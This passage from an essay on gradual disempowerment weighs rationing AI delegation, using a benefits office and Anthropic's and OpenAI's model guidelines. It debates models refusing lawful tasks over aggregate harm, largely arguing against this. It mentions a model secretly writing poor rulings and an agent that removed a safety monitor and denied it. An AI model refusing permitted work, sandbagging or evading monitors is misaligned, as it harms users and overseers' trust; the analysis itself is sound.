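| Cap on computing power | Rations | Chips, energy or calculations |

None of these tools counts the people who could take the work back.

### Required oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends (European Commission, *Article 14*).

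The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone these rules, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding claims for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

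The best case for required oversight is that it lets people use AI while keeping someone able to intervene, and it does not depend on knowing any threshold. The main objection is that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21 per cent lower than before. Telling such doctors about automation bias would not make up for the practice they had lost.

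Article 14 also applies to each system separately, so every benefits office could appoint an overseer who can press the stop button even as the number of officials who can decide a claim unaided falls below 200. The article comes closest to protecting a minimum number of competent people in its rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border control.

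### Rights to a human decision and bans on delegation

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the European right to refuse fully automated decisions also covers a credit agency's automated score, if lenders draw strongly on it when deciding whom to turn down. This is sensible, because such a score can determine the outcome even if a bank employee issues the refusal.

A right of this kind gives the choice to the person with most to lose, and no regulator has to weigh one decision against another. But the number of people who use it does not depend on how many officials need practice. If the 1,000 officials handle 100,000 claims a year, or 100 each, keeping 200 of them fully in practice takes 20,000 claims. If 2 per cent of claimants ask for a human, there are only 2,000 claims, which is enough work for 20 officials.

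Some laws require a human to make certain decisions, even if the person affected would prefer a machine. Since 1978, French law has forbidden courts to base a ruling about someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. Since 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other licensed health professional makes the decision. Insurers can still automate approvals, so the requirement applies only to the decisions most likely to hurt patients.

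Bans are clear and suit decisions that are few and important, but they are easy to evade. A judge can formally comply by signing a ruling that AI wrote, and it may be impossible to prove that she did not think it over. A ban on delegating a common kind of decision would also forbid all 1,000 officials to delegate when 800 could do so safely, which is the fault Feinberg found in blanket prohibition.

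### Taxes on automation and AI use

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for taxing automation. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then has less to spend on what all the firms in the industry sell. The firm gets the whole saving and bears only part of the lost sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so that automating it saves $70. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven equal firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of this. Suppose also that automation gets harder as it spreads, so that the extra cost of automating one more task is $1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated. Each firm then stops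 at 65 per cent, where the extra cost reaches $65, although all seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35 per cent. The tax that corrects this is

tax per task = lost sales × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

which is $35 × 6/7, or $30. The model's advantage is that it explains why firms might automate too much even if they can all see the consequences. Collecting the tax requires knowing how much each firm automates, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that a tax authority could estimate this from payrolls and purchasing records.

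However, this tax is based on lost sales, so it doesn't account for lost human control. It falls to zero if one firm has the whole market, because that firm bears the entire loss. It also falls to zero if displaced workers find equally well-paid jobs, and becomes a subsidy if they find better-paid ones. If one company used AI to take over all of a country's benefit claims and every official moved to a better-paid job, the tax wouldn't discourage the change, even though nobody would be left to catch the AI's mistakes.

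A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for more research on such taxes and lists the disempowerment of citizens among the risks that motivate them. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) supports token taxes for final consumers but not for businesses. It also opposes taxes on robots and computing power, which it compares to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

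That exemption makes sense if the aim is to raise money without discouraging investment, but protecting collective control would call for the opposite. Someone who chats with an AI about her holiday would pay, while a bank that let AI make all its lending decisions would not. Tokens are also a poor measure of a decision's importance, since refusing a benefit claim can take fewer of them than planning a holiday. And any price discourages the least valuable uses first, so even if the bank had to pay, the holiday chats might stop while the bank kept using AI to make loans.

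Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, are more favourable to taxes in general, partly because governments already know how to collect and audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax by a simple majority, while other laws might need a larger one. But Faivre and Cen warn that it is hard to define which activities count as AI, that companies may move their computing abroad, and that taxes are a poor way to address violations of rights. If losing collective control violates people's right to take part in government, a ministry should not be able to pay for permission to cause that loss. Taxes could still raise money to train officials.

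### Caps on computing power

Caps on computing power look most like pollution permits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose one for running AI models, though not for training them. Their aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Each company would receive free permits according to a formula:

permits = calculations performed × standard energy use per calculation × adjustment factor

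A company that used less energy than the standard could sell its spare permits. But a company that ran twice as many calculations would be entitled to twice as many permits, so the formula limits wasted energy more than it limits AI use. Even a fixed cap on energy would not limit delegation for long. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. If energy use per prompt fell as much, a company could answer thirty times as many prompts under the same cap.

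The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Countries cap the production of AI chips and robots and let companies trade permits for them. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider permits of this kind as a way to share the income from AI, which they expect to go increasingly to whoever owns the computers and robots. Sharing that income would make people richer, but it would not help them notice an AI's mistakes.

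Chips are easier to count than decisions, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. A cap would not have to cover every laptop. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, says that consumer chips might need permits or a redesign only if their production were on course to roughly double. A cap could also give institutions more time to train people and find out how many they need.

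The cap in the scenario would not determine which decisions people delegate. It lets production quadruple every year, a 64-fold increase in three years. Even a much tighter cap would leave more than enough computing power for AI to write every judgment in a country's highest court.

### Real benefits and a speculative harm

Any of these limits would certainly do some harm, while gradual disempowerment is only a forecast. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, objects that a tax on AI use would make AI more expensive to adopt. A ration would do similar harm. If AI can settle a claim in a day and an official takes six weeks, giving claims to a quarter of the officials to keep them in practice would make 25,000 people a year wait that long for their money. It seems wrong to make them wait because of a disaster that may never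 happen.

The best reply is that practised officials are useful even if the forecast of gradual disempowerment is wrong. Software fails, hackers attack it, and governments sometimes build unlawful rules into it, as Australia did with Robodebt. Suppose that keeping 250 officials in practice costs $20 million a year more than delegating their work, and that a serious fault nobody caught would cost $2 billion. Keeping them is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a fault by more than one percentage point. A government can make that estimate without deciding whether the forecast is right.

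A government that has been too cautious can also issue more permits next month, whereas one that has been too generous may need five years to train people. This argument is weaker when delegation saves lives, because the death of a patient who needed a faster diagnosis is also a permanent loss. The reply supports keeping a modest reserve of skilled people in an important profession, but it does not justify a tight cap on a whole economy's computing power, which could cost far more and is only indirectly connected to anyone's ability to correct mistakes.

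### Which decisions to ration

Unrestricted delegation to AI suits decisions that people can easily check and reverse, and that mainly affect those who make them. Travel bookings, email drafts and a shop's stock orders meet these conditions, so the harm principle gives almost no reason to interfere when people delegate them.

Rationing fits best where many trained people make similar decisions and mistakes are hard for anyone else to spot, as with benefit claims, tax assessments and medical scans. The ration should be a minimum number of people who stay in practice, with regular tests and enough trainees to replace those who retire. Rationing could also apply to the lending decisions of a few very large banks, while small firms remained free to delegate as they liked.

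Prohibition is best for the few decisions that exist to correct all the others, such as final appeals, votes on laws, and the regulator's own judgement of whether enough people are still in practice. Judges and legislators could still use AI for research, but they should have to reach the decision themselves. A ban would give up little of the benefit of AI because there are so few of these decisions, and if people delegated them, there might be nobody left who could reverse a mistake.

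## When one AI model makes the same choice for millions of users

A government that rationed delegation would have to keep track of thousands of offices. AI companies could change the total more quickly, because a few of their models make most of the decisions that people delegate. Feinberg had in mind many separate contributors, like the 100 households at the lake, each of which decides what to do with its own kilo. If all the households hired the same contractor to empty their tanks, the contractor's orders to its drivers would determine most of the total.

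### Answers and response policies

An answer is a model's reply to one user on one occasion, while a response policy is the way it answers all requests of one kind. Copies of a model are identical, so a company that trains its model to write a ruling for one official has in effect decided how the model will respond to every official who asks.

Suppose 10 million voters each ask a friend about a referendum, and one in a hundred changes their vote as a result. If the friends are evenly divided, about half of those 100,000 voters switch to yes and half to no, and the difference is usually a few hundred votes. Now suppose all 10 million ask the same AI model, which leans slightly towards yes and persuades the same share of them, so that all 100,000 switch to yes. Each answer is as harmless as a friend's opinion, but the model's consistent lean could decide a close referendum.

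Repeating a choice for millions of users multiplies its benefits as well as its harms, so scale alone is little evidence that the choice is wrong. If drafting a letter does ten units of good and one unit of harm, drafting ten million still does ten times as much good as harm. Looking at the whole policy matters when the harm grows faster than the benefit, or when it is too rare to notice in a single answer. If one in a million of the people who ask how a poison works intends to use it, a model that answers ten million of them will, on average, help ten would-be poisoners.

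A threshold has a similar effect. In the earlier example, at least 200 of the 1,000 officials who decide benefit claims must stay in practice. Suppose the officials use three models from three companies, and every official hands over her rulings if her model will write them.

| Model | Officials who use it | Still in practice if only this model declines | Still in practice if only this model agrees |
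|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| B | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 850 |

If all three models agree, nobody stays in practice. One official who changed her mind would only raise the number from 0 to 1, which would not prevent the loss of skill. But the company behind model A or model B could keep the number above 200 by changing its response policy, if its users stayed. The loss of skill is still an accumulative harm, because no company's policy is enough to cause it alone. If model A had 850 users, its company's policy would be enough, and the company would be like a household that carries 61 kg of waste down to the lake in sixty-one trips.

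Feinberg held that only human beings and their organisations can invade someone's interests, so on his view the contributor is the company that chose the response policy, not the model. The officials also contribute, but a lawmaker can find three companies more easily than a thousand officials.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted its models to apply broad principles in new situations rather than mechanically follow rules.

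Claude usually can't check who is writing, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding to all of them would be best. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. When senders could do little damage with the answer, Claude can help even if most of them mean harm.

This is sensible advice about poisoners, but it mainly addresses aggregative harms, such as those of drink-driving. In the benefits office, every official may mean well, so someone who imagined all 1,000 of them might find nobody with bad intentions but would still have to ask how many officials were left in practice.

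Another passage is about seizing power. In the past, people who tried this needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. Gradual disempowerment differs because nobody seizes power. The manager of the benefits office has lawful authority over it, and her request contains no sign that anything is wrong.

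Copies of one model are also more likely than soldiers to all make the same choice. If each of 10,000 soldiers independently has a one in ten chance of refusing an unlawful order, their general can expect about 1,000 refusals. If 10,000 copies of one model receive the same order, probably either almost all will refuse or almost all will obey. Replacing soldiers with copies of a model could therefore strengthen the check on a general if the model is well trained, but would remove that check if the model is badly trained.

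OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values could be reasons to consider the combined effect of a million similar answers.

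OpenAI nevertheless leaves a model little room to act on such reasons against its principal's wishes. Under its "chain of command", OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, and then the user's. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse requests only when the chain of command required it, and to act directly to benefit humanity only when instructed to. OpenAI explains elsewhere that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

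OpenAI's "red lines" are more promising. In 2025, the company promised that humanity would stay in control of how AI is used, and that it would not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. In a detailed comparison, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) found these principles unchanged. If a parliament let AI settle all its votes, OpenAI could reasonably regard this as eroding participation. But the red lines are commitments about company policy, so OpenAI would first have to decide that they covered the case and write a rule for its models.

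OpenAI also applied the idea of a response policy to refusals. Its models were not supposed to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", might shut some viewpoints out of public life. If a model refuses to help one user with an unpopular argument, she can write it herself, but if it refuses ten million users, the argument may become much rarer. Anyone who counts the accumulated effects of helping must also count those of refusing.

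Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and thinks this difference has, if anything, grown. It probably gives Claude more room than OpenAI's models to consider accumulated effects. But neither company appears to want its model to refuse an ordinary, lawful task just because many other people are delegating the same one.

### The case for weighing the total

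Perhaps they should want this, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI systems that faithfully follow instructions would not prevent gradual disempowerment, somebody has to consider the combined effect of those instructions. If a model carries out every lawful instruction, all the offices that use it also lose the resistance that human staff sometimes offered.

The companies also can't use their users' excuse. An official who says that her own delegation makes no difference may be right, because its expected harm is close to zero when everyone else is delegating too. But the response policy of the company behind model A affects 600 officials at once. The company chooses a policy even if it never thinks about the matter, because always writing the ruling is also a policy.

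A company can change how its model responds within weeks, while public rules can take years. The European Union, for example, has postponed its rules on human oversight. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that its models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Slow, accumulated harm seems to be one of these situations, because no user has reason to mention it.

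However, a model would usually have to guess how many of an official's colleagues still work by hand, because it receives only her request and the number may have changed since its training. The company behind model A can see that 600 officials ask for rulings, but it can't tell whether the other 400 use rival models or do the work themselves. If they do it themselves, the office has twice as many practised officials as it needs, and a refusal protects nobody. This suggests that the company should base any such policy on the best totals it can get, instead of leaving the model to estimate them in each conversation.

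### Rationing without public authority

The village at the lake can choose, question and replace the agency that hands out its permits, but nobody elected the company behind model A. An official also cannot appeal to a court when a model declines to draft her ruling. A ration set by a private company does not create the civic duty that Duff and Marshall rely on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company does not want control of AI to be concentrated in the hands of a few, and a company that decided how much each profession could delegate would add to that concentration.

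A company is free to decide what it sells, just as a contractor may turn down work. But the more offices depend on its model, the closer a refusal comes to working like a law. The company also usually earns more when people delegate more, so it is more likely to limit delegation too little than too much. OpenAI named protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the goals behind its Model Spec. A company with that goal will probably respond faster to scandals than to a slow loss of skill that nobody has noticed.

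Published conditions of use are fairer than a model's case-by-case judgement. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified what customers must do in high-risk fields such as health and finance, and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Anthropic announced the changes on 8 October and applied them from 12 November, so customers had five weeks to prepare. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Notice and consultation make a company's rules easier to accept, but the company still makes the final decision.

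### Refusing one user because of the others

In the benefits office, 800 of the 1,000 officials could delegate without doing any harm. If model A refuses an official who might have been one of them, it does so because of what her colleagues would do. Pharmacists also limit everyone's purchases of some drugs because a few buyers would misuse them, and most people accept this. But one misuse of a drug can kill someone, whereas the harm from too much delegation is only predicted, and for a country as a whole.

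A response policy also treats similar requests alike, so it tends towards the blanket permission or blanket prohibition that Feinberg wanted to avoid. The company could try to ration help at random. Suppose model A served all 1,000 officials and refused one request in five, in the hope that 200 of them would keep up their skills. Officials who were refused could ask again in a new conversation, and after up to three attempts each, only about eight would still be without a ruling. To prevent this, the company would have to run a permit scheme that recorded who had already used their share.

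### When users switch to another model

By refusing, the company behind model A can keep enough officials practiced at their work only if at least 200 of its 600 users stay and do that work themselves. The refusal fails if 401 of them move to model B or C. Those who move may also end up with a model that is worse at the job. OpenAI expected developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive in an open market, and the same should be true of companies that train models.

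A company's wish to avoid taking part in harm is a good reason to refuse to help a general overthrow a government, even if a rival would help him, but it is a weak reason to refuse an official who wants to clear her backlog. Refusing her makes claimants wait longer and, if she switches to a rival's model, does not keep anyone in practice at the work. Users are less likely to switch over a small inconvenience than over a refusal, so a milder policy may do more good.

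### Protecting human control by limiting human choices

Suppose an elected parliament passes a law allowing AI to settle benefit claims, and the leading models decline to do it. Officials keep their skills because they still settle the claims themselves, but AI companies have overruled a decision that voters' representatives were entitled to make. If this happened in enough ministries, people would lose some of the collective control that those skills were supposed to protect.

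OpenAI recognises this danger in the current Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked and encourage her to think again, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. Mowshowitz understands OpenAI to mean that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

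A model's refusal takes more control away from people when they can do less without the model. If an office still has enough practised officials to decide the claims themselves, a refusal only delays the work. Once the office has lost those skills, it has to accept whatever the model does or refuses to do. A policy of refusal is therefore least dangerous early on, when the evidence of accumulated harm is weakest. By the time the harm is obvious, people may depend so heavily on the model that a refusal gives it, or the company behind it, a great deal of power.

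A secret refusal would be worse, because if a model deliberately wrote poor rulings to discourage officials from delegating, nobody could object to the policy or correct it. It also matters whether companies can reliably get their models to follow any policy. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that a week before the update it disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. These problems are a good reason not to let models act on their own forecasts about society.

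These objections are much weaker when someone asks for help seizing power, because such requests are rare, the people who make them have no right to the help, and a mistaken refusal usually does little damage. For ordinary delegation, the objections seem strong enough that a model should not refuse a request on the grounds that many like it could add up to harm, unless a public rule requires it to.

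### Warnings and approvals

A model can warn a user without overruling her. OpenAI compared its model to a conscientious employee who politely pushes back when a request seems against the user's interests but respects her final decision. The current Spec gives the example of someone about to send an angry email that she might later regret.

This works well for the email because the sender herself will suffer most of the harm. An official who lets AI write her rulings suffers very little of the harm if her country runs short of practised officials, so she can believe the warning and still have no reason to act on it. Warning everybody also wastes time. If ten million people each spend five seconds reading a warning, they spend about 14,000 hours in all, and they may learn to ignore warnings that matter more. The model should save this warning for people who can change the total, such as a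 manager who asks it to take over a whole department's work. It could point out that nobody would be left to check the results, and ask whether she wants to keep some staff in practice.

Companies can also keep a person involved in decisions. OpenAI required its models to agree with the user in advance on what they may do alone and when they must pause for approval. It also recognised that asking people to confirm trivial steps could train them to confirm everything automatically. A few approvals at important points are therefore better than many small ones. But approving a decision gives an official much less practice than making it, so the model should not show its ruling until the official has recorded her own.

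How well such safeguards work depends on who can turn them off. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision of the Spec lets users override the section on controlling and communicating side effects, such as deleting files or sending emails, which they formally could not do before. This respects users' choices, but it also lets an office in a hurry remove many of the pauses.

### Help that preserves skill

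An AI model can also help people while keeping them able to do the work themselves. In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a developer sets the model up as a math tutor and tells it to give hints instead of solutions. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model is supposed to keep giving hints and ask the student how to start. Hints seem to preserve skill, judging by the GPT-4 experiment that Park and colleagues cite.

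The tutor can reasonably refuse the student's requests because whoever set it up asked it to, and because the student is there to learn. But if the model insisted on teaching an experienced official who only wants to finish her work, it would be treating her like a schoolchild. Under Anthropic's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for code need not get a programming lesson.

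A default that users can switch off avoids most of this problem. Suppose the model normally prompts officials for their own view of a claim before it offers one, and 750 of the 1,000 officials turn this off. The other 250 still get some practice, and the office needs only 200 who are fully competent. A default can therefore partly replace a ration without forcing anyone to take part. But nobody controls how many officials turn it off. If the software becomes more convenient and 900 do, only 100 still get the practice and the office falls short of the 200 it needs, possibly without anyone noticing.

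### Reporting totals to a public regulator

Each company sees only its own users. If companies had to report how many officials their models write rulings for, a regulator could add up 600, 250 and 150 and find that all 1,000 officials were delegating their rulings. It could then test the officials' skills and decide whether to set a limit.

The companies already have some of the means to do this. Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude, and OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for breaches of its usage policies. OpenAI does not want its models to report people to the authorities, which is reasonable because officials could not use a model freely if it might report them. A company can instead report totals for a profession without naming anyone.

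Such reports would leave out models that people run on their own computers, and they would count requests without measuring skill. Companies that feared a limit would have a reason to undercount, so the regulator would need the power to audit them. Reporting also changes nothing unless the regulator acts on it. But among the milder options, only reporting addresses both the model's lack of information about the total and the company's lack of authority to set a limit.

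### What each view of contributions supports

If Parfit is right that imperceptible harms count, each answer may do a small harm that a company should weigh against the benefit to the user. For most requests the benefit is far larger, so on this view the model should usually help people, and do so in a way that preserves their skill if that causes them little inconvenience.

On Kagan's view, the companies behind models A and B have a strong reason to change their response policies if their users will stay, because either company could keep enough officials in practice. The company behind model C can't do so alone, so on this view it has little reason to try unless others might join it. On Nefsky's and Gunnemyr's views, it has a reason as long as the outcome is still open. That fits the skill-preserving default, which would burden the company little and might help even if it doesn't decide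 the outcome.

Parfit's appeal to groups and Brennan's clean hands principle most strongly support refusing when another model will certainly agree. They are most convincing when the group is doing something plainly terrible, like Brennan's firing squad. Officials who delegate their rulings are more like the supermarket shoppers in Jubb's example, who did nothing wrong. Kahn's duty to organise instead supports reporting totals and backing a public rule. Duff and Marshall explain why a company should obey that rule once it exists, even if its own model's effect is negligible.

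The original puzzle arises from the view that the law may restrict only conduct that is harmful in itself. This view is less of an obstacle to restricting a company than it was to restricting individuals. It rules out restricting an official whose delegation makes no difference, but it is less clear that it rules out restricting a company whose response policy does make a difference. The company could not claim that its own contribution was too small to matter, though it could argue that its users chose to delegate, and a critic would still have to show that the loss violated somebody's rights.
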